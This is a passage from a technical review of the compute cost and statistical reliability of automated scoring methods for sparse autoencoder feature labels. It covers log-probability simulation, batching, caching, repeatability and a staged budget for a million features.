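Most of the remaining savings come from looking at the next-token probabilities directly instead of generating text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, need a single pass per feature. They first multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and see how far the best-placed of those tokens rises:

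**output score = P_steered − P_clean, where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability**

The prompt is about five tokens long, and the clean value is the same kind of baseline for every feature. A dictionary of 131,072 features would take about 655,000 tokens, less than a fifteenth of the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used to collect activations (calculated). The method needs no scorer model, but it also doesn't test a written label. The score shows whether a feature has the output effect that its direction implies, so it can be used to choose features for a fuller intervention test with little compute. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the features sampled from Gemma 2. Features with high output scores also rarely promoted tokens that closely matched the ones that activate them, which fits the negative correlation with fuzzing.

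The filter's benefit for steering is less clear. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, their strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Those scores are 1.9 and 1.2 times the scores of their own unfiltered features (calculated). The two- to threefold figure fits a comparison with the benchmark's original results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) got better steering by selecting features according to how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) dropped the output score from its selection procedure and found, to its authors' surprise, that performance barely fell.

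Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do test a written label in *From Input to Output*. They amplify the feature in a context where it is already active and list the tokens whose scores rise and fall most. A judge marks the tokens that fit the label. The label gains credit for the share of the total rise that it covers and loses credit for falling tokens that it covers, so a vague label that fits everything scores badly. The judge reads a few dozen tokens instead of 60 passages. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's work as judge, the two agreed on 87.1 per cent of pass-or-fail judgements.

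One score therefore takes little compute, but Liu and colleagues use it inside an agent that rewrites its labels for up to ten rounds. The agent uses 758,000 tokens per feature, 44 times as many as detection (calculated), while a simpler method that writes one label from the changed tokens uses 4,840. The agent's labels scored 66.7 per cent and the simpler method's 27.8 per cent, although only the agent could revise its labels against the score. Among 215 features with good labels for both input and output, the input and output meanings differed for 70.7 per cent. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

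A gradient would take even less compute, since one backward pass through the model gives the approximate effect of a small change in every feature at once. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) treats this first-order effect as separate from how strongly a feature is associated with an output, and shows that a stronger association need not mean a larger effect. But the approximation holds only for small changes. In the paper's tests, typical steering moved the activations almost entirely in directions that the sampled natural prompts never covered, so a researcher who wants to know what strong steering does still has to run the intervention.

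Full steering tests are still practical on a sample of features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) steers 1,000 features per method, using a 192-token prompt and generating up to 32 new tokens. It tests five fixed strengths instead of searching for the best one. Including the unsteered run, this takes about 1,300 subject-model tokens per feature (calculated). The paper reports each feature's best result across the five strengths, whereas Paulo and colleagues compare features at equal strength.

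## How much do log-probabilities, batching and caching save?

Paulo and colleagues' token counts depend on how they ran the scorer. They put five contexts in each detection or fuzzing prompt. The dollar figures are based on full price for every input token, and the cheaper form of simulation needs log-probabilities that many sellers withhold. Anyone can change the number of contexts in a prompt or use a server with caching, but access to log-probabilities depends on who runs the scorer.

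### Simulation in a single pass

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token at each position, even when the prompt already contains the next token. All-at-once simulation takes its predictions from these probabilities.

The prompt begins with instructions and worked examples, which list the tokens of a text one per line, each followed by a tab and its activation from 0 to 10. Then come the label and the test context in the same layout, but with "unknown" in place of every activation. The software reads the scorer's probabilities just after each tab, when the scorer has processed the token but not the placeholder, so the scorer doesn't need to generate an answer. The worked examples start with a few "unknown" lines before switching to real numbers, which makes a number a plausible continuation on any line.

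Suppose the label describes the tight end position in American football, and the token is "end" in "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski". The server might return these log-probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Possible next token | Log-probability | Probability | Activation × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.92 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 9 | −1.39 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | −1.90 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 7 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
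| 0 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| unknown | −2.30 | 0.10 | ignored |

The prediction is the mean of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

**predicted activation = Σ a × p(a) ÷ Σ p(a), for a = 0, 1, …, 10**

Here the mean is 7.30 ÷ 0.90, or about 8.1. A scorer limited to one number would have output 8, and would still have done so if the 0.25 probability on 9 had been on 0 instead. The mean would have fallen to about 5.6, so it carries some information about the scorer's uncertainty.

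A single pass gives a prediction for each of the 32 tokens in a context. Each prediction uses only the text up to that token, which is fair because the feature's true activation can't depend on later text either.

### Simulation without prompt log-probabilities

Some providers return log-probabilities only for the tokens that the model writes. In that case, the software can send a separate prompt for each token, so a 32-token context needs 32 prompts. Each prompt contains the text up to that token, and the scorer replies with a single number. The software then uses the log-probabilities of the possible numbers to calculate a weighted mean, as before.

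If the seller returns only text, the scorer has to write out all its predictions. It receives the list of tokens with blanks and copies the list with the numbers filled in. If the copy doesn't match the original list, the software can't match the numbers to the tokens, and it records zero for the whole context even if the label is good.

The published token counts for token-by-token simulation fit the copying procedure much better than the one with 32 prompts, one per token. Apart from the fixed instructions and examples, the scorer reads 459 tokens per context and writes 467, as it would if it copied out the list. With one prompt per token, the same counts would leave about 141 tokens in each prompt for the instructions and worked examples, which is hardly enough. The table compares the three procedures for 100 contexts, with the middle row calculated by assuming prompts of 850 tokens, the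 length of a detection prompt.

| What the scorer returns | Procedure | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for the prompt | All at once | 104,900 | 5 |
| Log-probabilities for written tokens only | One prompt per token | about 2,720,000 | 3,200 |
| Text only | Copy the list with numbers | 496,900 | 46,700 |

Using a separate prompt for each token makes sense only if the prompts are very short, as they were in Chen's experiments with Jev, or if the server caches the opening they share.

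All-at-once simulation therefore needs 4.7 times fewer input tokens than the published figure for token-by-token simulation, and almost no output tokens. It is 5.2 times cheaper if output tokens cost the same as input tokens, and 7.0 times cheaper if they cost five times as much. About 93 per cent of the reduction in input comes from the fixed part of the prompt, which takes 875 tokens per context for all-at-once simulation and 4,510 for token-by-token (all calculated). The token-by-token method needs longer worked examples because each one shows its list twice, first blank and then filled in.

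### Who can read the log-probabilities

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write labels but the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate, because the public API returned log-probabilities for GPT-3.5 and not for GPT-4. Bills and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had simulated with GPT-4, which outside researchers therefore could not do.

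In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found their features easier to describe than neurons or random directions. The weaker scorer doesn't undermine this finding, because GPT-3.5 scored all of them. But it makes their scores hard to compare with those Bills and colleagues obtained, since the scorer affects the result. The test was also small, with ten 64-token fragments per feature, half of them chosen for strong activations.

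Paulo and colleagues later met the same obstacle with the leading closed models, but anyone who runs an open model can request log-probabilities for the prompt from their own server. The documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how to do this with vLLM, a common open-source server. The request works only with streaming turned off, so the reply arrives all at once. Inspect's example requests one log-probability per position, which is enough to measure how well a model predicts a given text. Simulation needs the probabilities of all eleven numbers, so it has to request more per position, usually 15.

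Since August 2025, EleutherAI's library Delphi has used all-at-once simulation by default when the scorer runs locally, and the more expensive procedure when the scorer is behind an API. Someone who wants the cheaper simulation will therefore usually have to choose an open scorer.

### Graded verdicts

Detection and fuzzing can use log-probabilities too, and they need only those for the tokens that the scorer writes. When the scorer returns a list such as [1,0,0,0,1], the software can read the probabilities of "1" and "0" at each place in the list:

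**graded verdict = p(1) ÷ (p(0) + p(1))**

Using log-probabilities to grade the scorer's verdicts takes no extra tokens, and it lets the researcher report the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate (AUROC). This area is the probability that a randomly chosen active context gets a higher verdict than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counted as half. If the verdicts are only ones and zeros, AUROC equals the balanced accuracy. With graded verdicts, it also reflects the order of contexts that would otherwise have received the same verdict.

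An invented example with three active and three inactive contexts shows the difference:

| Label | Verdicts on active contexts | Verdicts on inactive contexts | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.95, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The scorer misses one active context with each label. The miss is narrow with label A, and all the active contexts still rank above the inactive ones, but with label B the scorer assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

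AUROC also doesn't depend on the scorer's threshold for answering 1 rather than 0, which helps when comparing two scorers if one answers 1 more readily. Using it for detection and fuzzing would also put them on the same scale as embedding and surprisal scoring, for which Paulo and colleagues already report AUROC.

It is less clear how much graded verdicts improve a score in practice. Paulo and colleagues suggest that token probabilities could improve detection and fuzzing, but they did not measure the gain. Delphi includes the option but leaves it off by default. A group that runs its own scorer pays nothing extra for the probabilities, so it has little reason not to store them and compute both scores.

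### More contexts in each prompt

A detection prompt has about 850 input tokens. Of these, 595 are instructions and worked examples, and the other 255 are the label and five contexts, or 51 per context. For 100 contexts with k in each prompt:

**input tokens ≈ 59,500 ÷ k + 5,100**

With one context per prompt, scoring a feature takes about 64,600 tokens. Five contexts per prompt bring this down to 17,000, twenty to 8,100 and a hundred to 5,700. (The formula slightly overstates the token count of large prompts, because it repeats the label for every context.) Most of the saving comes from the first few contexts, since going from one to five saves 47,600 tokens and going from five to a hundred saves only another 11,300. Output hardly changes, because the scorer still writes one digit and one comma per context.

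By the same formula, much of detection's published advantage over all-at-once simulation comes from batching, because the published counts put only one context in each simulation prompt. Simulation reads 6.2 times as many tokens as detection with five contexts per prompt, but only 1.6 times as many as detection with one. If five contexts could share a simulation prompt, simulation would need about 35,000 tokens, twice as many as detection with five (all calculated).

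Judged by average accuracy alone, putting more texts in each prompt seems safe. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets that experts had already labelled, with between one and 1,000 tweets per prompt. For six of the models, accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy at one, while token costs fell by more than 80 per cent. The most robust model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never lost more than 1.1 points. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that prompts with more than one text were the most accurate in more than half of its set-ups with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although accuracy fell markedly at 1,000 texts per prompt.

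The small reasoning models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did worse, losing between 27 and 36 points at the largest batch sizes, partly because many of their answers were not valid lists. GPT-5 nano began to decline at five tweets per prompt. Pipal and colleagues ran each condition only once, with one shuffled order. Of their four tasks, the yes-or-no judgement of relevance is the most like detection. It was also the most sensitive to batch size in relative terms, and most models lost five to nine points on it by 1,000 tweets per prompt.

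For the other six models, at most 1.5 per cent of answers were malformed at any batch size, but a rare failure matters more in a large prompt. With five contexts per prompt, a feature loses five of its 100 verdicts when a list is malformed. With a hundred, it loses its whole score, and the software has to send the prompt again.

Pipal and colleagues tested another way to save money that could also work for scoring: asking several questions about each tweet in one prompt. For the seven models other than GPT-5 nano, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of the single-question result with up to ten questions, but fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points with 25. A four-question prompt padded to the same length with filler text did as well as the ordinary four-question prompt, so the number of questions caused the loss. The equivalent in detection would be to test several labels on the same contexts. This would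 suit rival labels for one feature better than labels for different features, because active contexts differ between features.

### How neighbouring contexts change a verdict

Average accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change, as long as the changes cancel out. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task, 25 to a prompt, and then reshuffled the items into new prompts. On two ambiguous tasks, judging harmful comments and grading short answers, reshuffling changed between 11 and 22 per cent of the decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instructions. Yet AUROC against human labels differed by no more than 0.033 between batched and one-item prompts.

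In one case, a small Qwen model graded a student's answer as correct, with a probability of 0.97, when the answer was alone in the prompt. In two of three random batches, it graded the same answer as only partly correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85. Graded verdicts would not have exposed this inconsistency, because the probability was high each time.

Xie and Alanwar traced the effect to the text that comes before a verdict, both the model's own earlier verdicts and the neighbouring items. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring items changed 9 to 26 per cent. Reordering the other items changed only 4 per cent of decisions for items in first place, where the model has not yet written any verdict, but about 10 to 12 per cent in the other places they tested.

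To explain why so many decisions change, they assume that the model has a hidden score for each item and answers yes when the score passes a threshold. If a new batch accounts for a small share D of the variation in those scores, and the threshold is at the median, then:

**share of decisions that change ≈ √(2D) ÷ π**

A share of 1 per cent changes about 4.5 per cent of decisions, and a share of 10 per cent changes about 14 per cent. Because the number of changed decisions grows with the square root of the share, even a slight influence on the scores changes a noticeable number of decisions, and averaging it away is expensive. Majority votes over nine different orders of the same batch still left 52 to 60 per cent of the changes.

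The effect is probably smaller for detection. A prompt usually has five contexts rather than 25, so a fifth of them are in the first position, where decisions are stable. Larger models were also steadier, with reshuffling changing 6 to 15 per cent of decisions for four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. On an easy task, sorting star ratings into two groups, reshuffling changed fewer than 4 per cent of decisions, but many contexts in which a feature is only weakly active are as ambiguous as a borderline exam answer.

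Suppose that reshuffling changes 10 of a feature's 100 verdicts, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The feature's accuracy then typically moves by about three percentage points (√10 ÷ 100, calculated). That matters when ranking individual features or choosing between two similar labels, but hardly affects the average of a whole dictionary, where the changes cancel out. Keeping the same contexts in the same order for both labels removes one source of noise. Hida and colleagues (2026) did this in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* when they compared conditions in which a model screened research papers in batches of 20. The effect of batching can vary widely. Xie and Alanwar report that between 1 and 27 per cent of the decisions in that study differed from those made with one paper per prompt.

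Scoring several contexts in one prompt could raise scores as well as add noise. A feature's active contexts tend to resemble each other, so a scorer that sees several of them together might pick out the group even if the label is vague. Pipal and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a task on which several of their models improved with larger prompts. The effect can't be large for wrong labels, because Paulo and colleagues found that random labels had a median detection score of 0.51, close to chance, with five contexts per prompt. It could still raise the scores of labels that are roughly right, and running detection on the same features with one and with five contexts per prompt would show by how much.

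The wording of the prompt may matter too. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing instructions include a warning that all or none of the examples might be correct. Their detection instructions do not, so a scorer may be more likely to give similar numbers of ones and zeros.

### Prefix caching

Caching, like larger prompts, reduces the cost of repeated text, but it can do so with only one context per prompt. The instructions and worked examples are the same for every feature, so they can be cached and reused across millions of prompts, as long as the label and contexts come last.

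Paulo and colleagues list how many tokens a server could cache. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Method | Input tokens | Cacheable | Tokens left at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 5,400 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 5,100 |
| All-at-once simulation | 104,900 | 87,500 | 17,400 |
| Token-by-token simulation | 496,900 | 451,000 | 45,900 |

In July 2024, EleutherAI measured a larger cacheable share for detection, at 725 of 778 tokens. But the remaining 53 tokens are too few for five contexts of 32 tokens each, so the later figures are a better guide.

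If cached tokens were free, all-at-once simulation would be billed for 3.2 times as many input tokens as fuzzing, instead of 5.4 times. Caching helps token-by-token simulation much less, because servers can't cache the 46,700 tokens that the scorer writes. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, making cached tokens free would raise that method's cost from 35 to 42 times that of fuzzing (all figures calculated).

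In practice, cached input is almost free. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal $2. The next table shows the calculated input cost of detection at these prices for 100,000 features with 100 contexts each. It excludes the few hundred output tokens per feature.

| Contexts per prompt | Input tokens per feature | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
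| 1 | 64,600 | $12,900 | $1,620 |
| 5 | 17,000 | $3,400 | $1,140 |
| 20 | 8,100 | $1,620 | $1,050 |
| 100 | 5,700 | $1,140 | $1,030 |

Sending one context per prompt with caching costs the same as sending twenty per prompt without it. Caching cuts the price of the fixed text to a twentieth, and putting twenty contexts in each prompt cuts the number of times that text is sent by the same factor. With caching on, going from five contexts to twenty saves only 8 per cent of the input cost, a small saving given the added risk of malformed lists and unstable verdicts. Going from five contexts to one raises the input cost by about 42 per cent, which at these prices would add about $480 for 100,000 features. Xie and Alanwar recommend using one item per prompt, with a cached opening, for ambiguous items.

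Caching could save less if a seller charges extra to store the opening, although the charge hardly matters when so many prompts reuse it. A seller may also cache only openings above a certain length, and detection's is short, at 595 tokens. If it is too short, a researcher could add worked examples until it qualifies, or put more contexts in each prompt.

Caching may not help all-at-once simulation. A cache stores the model's internal computation for the prompt's opening, but not the log-probabilities of the opening's tokens. If the server has to return log-probabilities for the entire prompt, it may have to process the opening again each time. Simulation would then still need to process all 104,900 tokens, while fuzzing would need only 5,400, a ratio of 19 (calculated).

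On a rented GPU, caching reduces running time rather than a separate item on the bill. EleutherAI's timings from July 2024 already include caching, so it can't shorten the three months that a dictionary of 131,072 features would take at that speed.

### Delayed processing

Sellers also give discounts to customers who can wait for their answers. Anthropic, for example, charged half price for batch jobs in 2025. This kind of discount lowers the cost of every scoring method by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the batch discount applied on top of the caching discount, the input for detection with one context per prompt would cost about $810 for 100,000 features (calculated from the table above).

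Delayed processing suits scoring a finished set of labels, because no prompt depends on the answer to another. An agent that revises each label after seeing its score has to wait for the results of each round, so a delay of hours per round could make ten rounds take days.

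## How many contexts and how many features have to be scored?

The number of contexts and features to score depends on how the scores will be used. To compare two dictionaries, a researcher needs only the average score of each, which a random sample of 1,000 features per dictionary estimates to within about 0.01. At the Llama prices that Paulo and colleagues published, detection scoring costs about $6 for a sample of that size and about $5,900 for a million features. Deciding which labels to trust requires an accurate score for each feature, which takes many more contexts per feature and possibly a better choice of contexts.

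### The average score of a dictionary

The error in an average depends on how much the features differ and how many of them the researcher samples:

**standard error of the average = standard deviation of feature scores ÷ √(number of features)**

In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74, with the middle half of the scores between 0.63 and 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.16. The standard error of the mean score is then 0.016 with 100 features and 0.005 with 1,000 (calculated). The formula doesn't include the dictionary's size, so 1,000 features are enough for a dictionary of 100,000 or 30 million.

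A smaller dictionary for the same model, with 16,000 features, had a median of 0.70. A gap of 0.04 would be nearly six times its standard error with 1,000 features from each dictionary, but less than twice its standard error with 100. Even with 1,000, gaps below about 0.014 would be within the margin of error (all calculated).

Individual feature scores can be rough because their errors mostly cancel in the average. With 1,000 features, cutting the contexts per feature from 100 to 10 reduces the cost to a tenth and raises the standard error only from 0.0052 to 0.0065 (calculated). Benchmarks therefore use few contexts per feature. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, scores each feature on 14 passages, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses the same score. *Beyond Token Scale* samples 1,000 features per method and scores each on only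 four active and four inactive contexts.

Scoring more features doesn't remove every error. Ten of the 14 passages in *SAEBench* are random text, in which most features are inactive, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71 per cent of the time. *Beyond Token Scale* uses the harmonic mean of the accuracies on active and inactive contexts, which drops sharply when either is low. If both true accuracies are 0.8, four contexts of each kind give an average score of 0.77 rather than 0.8, however many features the researcher adds (calculated). Every method in the comparison has this bias, though not necessarily to the same degree.

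The average also leaves out features that rarely fire. In the 131,000-feature dictionary, about 15 per cent of features never fired in 10 million tokens of text, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten active contexts per feature, their sample for one model shrank from 258 features to 143, and a larger sample would still leave out the features that rarely fire.

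### The score of a single feature

If a label lets the scorer judge a context correctly with probability p, the standard error of the label's score after n contexts is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The table shows this error for a label with a true accuracy of 0.8. The third column shows how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between features, assuming that true scores vary as much as in the Gemma dictionary. All figures are calculated.

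| Contexts per feature | Standard error | Share of variation that is real | Detection with Llama, 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 43% | $29 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 79% | $147 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 94% | $588 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 98% | $2,350 |

With five contexts, this label would get a perfect score a third of the time. With 100, its score would usually fall between 0.72 and 0.88. That is enough to tell a good label from a useless one, but telling a label at 0.80 from one at 0.85 takes about 440 contexts for each (calculated). Comparing two labels for the same feature takes fewer if the scorer judges both on the same contexts, because the two scores then share some of the error.

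Choosing the label with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose a researcher tests five equally good labels, each with a true accuracy of 0.8, on separate sets of 20 contexts. The highest of the five scores will average about 0.90 (calculated). Testing the chosen label again on fresh contexts removes the bias.

If the scorer makes no false alarms on 50 inactive contexts, its real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the text. At a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, a label for such a feature would match at least 60 inactive contexts in ordinary text for every active one (calculated). Balanced accuracy would still be at least 0.97 if the scorer recognised every active context, so a high score doesn't show that the label would find the feature in a corpus.

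### Repeating the test with different contexts

The formula assumes that only the contexts vary and that the scorer judges each one independently. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how stable scores are in practice by varying one part of the procedure at a time: four text corpora, five random draws of contexts, two explainers, and four wordings of each label. They took features from two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features per experiment. They scored the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations all occur in texts that fit the label.

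For each draw, the software picked 10 contexts at random from a feature's 100 most active, and the explainer wrote a new label from them. Detection used 10 active and 10 inactive contexts. The reported number of model calls works out to one per label and one per score (calculated), so the scorer apparently judged all 20 contexts in a single prompt.

Their main measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

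**ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)**

An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and an ICC of 0 means the scores contain no stable information about which feature is better. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor. The ICC depends on how much the features differ and on how noisy the scores are. If a feature's score varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.9 when the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, but only 0.14 when it is 0.02 (calculated).

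The table shows the results for three of the scores, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of contexts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

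Simulation and detection scores change little when a feature gets a different label and the contexts stay the same, but a new draw of contexts changes the ranking almost completely. In all five draws, one Pythia feature received nearly the same label, which described algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, although its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that labels are similar across draws therefore can't replace repeating the test on new contexts.

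The ten best features by detection also changed from draw to draw. On average, two top-ten lists shared fewer than one feature, which is at or near chance (calculated from the overlap figures). Yet the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia and at about 0.60 on Apertus, so a group that looked only at the averages would have thought the test highly repeatable.

Average scores are harder to compare when the corpus changes. On Pythia, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, but only from 0.657 to 0.678 across three types of autoencoder. If two papers use different corpora, an apparent difference between their autoencoders could easily come from the text.

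### Would more contexts help?

For detection, more contexts should help. If the draws are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k of them:

**reliability of k draws = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)**

To reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good, detection would need about 14 draws per feature on Pythia (280 contexts) and about 39 on Apertus (nearly 800 contexts). At the Llama price, scoring 100,000 features would then cost about $1,600 on Pythia and $4,600 on Apertus. These calculated figures are rough, partly because each draw also used a new label. Repeating the experiment with a fixed label and at least 100 contexts would be a better test, but no one has done so yet.

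The features in this experiment were also unusually hard to rank, because their detection scores within a draw had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, a third of the figure for the Gemma dictionary. If 20 contexts had been the only problem, features as varied as those in the Gemma dictionary would have had an ICC of about 0.75 (calculated). The clear label about algebra scored only 0.65 against random text, so the scorer was probably missing many active contexts. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.52 and 0.55 across the draws, barely above chance, so there was little signal for a second draw to reproduce. The poor reliability may therefore be partly due to this set-up, which used a single large prompt, rather than to detection and fuzzing in general.

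Another result suggests that scores for single features can be reliable. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active contexts of all strengths and 100 inactive ones, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between detection and fuzzing scores across 800 features. Very noisy scores could not agree this well unless their errors were related, which is possible here because both tests used the same labels.

The other result comes from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which tested features without labels. The scorer saw four active contexts and one inactive one, and had to identify the inactive one. On 56 features, with 100 such prompts per feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated at 0.84 with that of people who saw 10 to 20 prompts per feature. About a third of the features scored above 80 per cent and one in seven below 30 per cent. The study compared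 different judges but did not test the same judge on fresh draws, so it only partly answers the doubts about repeatability.

More contexts may help simulation less. Its average score on Pythia across the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Chance can't explain swings this large in an average over more than 200 features. On Apertus, a different model with different features, the averages were almost the same, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13.

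The cause must be something that all the features in a draw shared. For example, a common random seed could have picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of contexts, in the same order. If the scorer also tended to give higher numbers to texts near the start of a prompt, every feature's correlation would rise or fall together. Shuffling the contexts separately for each feature would prevent this. But even without this shared variation, the ICC would be only about 0.1 on Pythia and lower on Apertus (calculated). The simulation prompt asked for one number per text, so the result may not apply to simulation that predicts every token.

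Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one scorer and one layer of each subject model, and that their estimates of how much each choice contributes are approximate. They also acknowledge that they studied whether scores are repeatable, not whether they are correct. A low ICC across corpora can be legitimate, since a feature for legal text should score differently on computer code. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two general collections of mostly web text.

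They recommend repeating the test on several draws before relying on the scores, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. Scoring five draws of 100 contexts for 250 features by detection with Llama would cost about $7 (calculated), so cost is little reason to skip the check.

### Getting more from each context

Choosing contexts carefully can reduce the number needed. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid human raters to score labels for neurons in image models. They used a cheap model to estimate which images fit each label, then favoured images with a high estimate and a high activation. They weighted the raters' answers to correct for the uneven selection. This method needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

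An embedding model could make the estimate for text with little compute. The saving would probably be smaller than 30-fold, because detection already includes far more active contexts than a uniform sample would. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried selecting images by activation alone, which worked less well but still beat uniform sampling.

Researchers can also estimate the error of a score without using more tokens. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples the test data with replacement, chooses a label for each resampled set, and counts how often each label is chosen. Resampling a scorer's stored verdicts in the same way gives every feature's score an error bar. It can't detect an error that affects all the contexts, such as one caused by an unsuitable corpus.

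### Scoring in stages

Most features don't need an expensive test. EleutherAI suggested starting with cheap methods and leaving detailed ones for later, and tried two rules that don't need a language model as a scorer. One finds features that respond to a token's position in the text, by measuring how well the position predicts the activation. These made up less than 0.1 per cent of the features in each layer of GPT-2, so removing them saves almost nothing.

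The rule for single-token features is more useful. It selects features with no more than 20 different tokens among the top 80 per cent of their activations. For each of those tokens, the software builds two nonsense sentences from the token and 19 random tokens, then checks whether the feature still fires. If it does, the surrounding text doesn't matter, and a list of the tokens is an adequate label. EleutherAI found that such features made up a substantial part of GPT-2's earlier layers. The check takes at most about 800 tokens per feature (calculated), and only the subject model has to process them.

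The next step can be an embedding screen, which Paulo and colleagues estimate uses 4,000 tokens per feature for 100 contexts and costs about $50 per 100,000 features. Embedding scores agree only loosely with the other scores, so the threshold should be lenient. Assuming normally distributed scores and the rank correlations they report, dropping the fifth of features with the lowest embedding scores would lose about 4 per cent of the features in the top half by detection score and about 11 per cent of those in the top half by fuzzing score (calculated). Setting the low-scoring features aside for relabelling is safer than discarding them.

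Detection with 20 contexts can then sort the rest roughly, and a longer test can follow for features that matter or fall near the threshold. Agents should come last because they are expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one in a research programme in autumn 2025 and paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6 per cent over three scores, against 83.8 per cent for ordinary Delphi labels. The agent did correct some wrong labels, including one that described a feature for television-related nouns as a feature for the word "on". It may therefore be worth the money for features that people will study closely, but not as a way to raise scores.

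They also grouped features by the share of total activation that comes from the most common token. The best labels averaged 92 per cent for the five most concentrated features and 77 per cent for the five most diffuse. This share can be computed from stored activations, so it could help decide which features need a longer test, although the groups were very small.

### A budget for a million features

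All costs in the budget below are calculated from the published Llama and embedding prices. The budget assumes that the single-token rule settles 10 per cent of the features, that the embedding screen sets aside a fifth of the rest, and that the researchers want careful scores for 100,000 features. The number of features at each later stage is also assumed.

| Stage | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
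| Detection and fuzzing on a random sample, 100 contexts | 1,000 | $13 |
| Single-token rule | 1,000,000 | under $10 |
| Embedding screen, 100 contexts | 900,000 | $470 |
| Detection, 20 contexts | 720,000 | $850 |
| Detection and fuzzing, 100 fresh contexts | 100,000 | $1,260 |
| Detection and fuzzing on features the screen set aside | 1,000 | $13 |
| All-at-once simulation | 1,000 | $36 |
| Agent | 500 | $195–$850 |
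| **Total** | | **about $2,800–$3,500** |

Detection and fuzzing on 100 contexts for every feature would cost about $12,600. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the labels adds $200 to either plan, but the figure is about $580 if it includes the contexts and instructions in the prompt at the Llama price (calculated). The random sample has to come from the whole dictionary before any filtering, because the features left after filtering are no longer typical. The sample from the rejected features shows how many good features the screen is wrongly rejecting.

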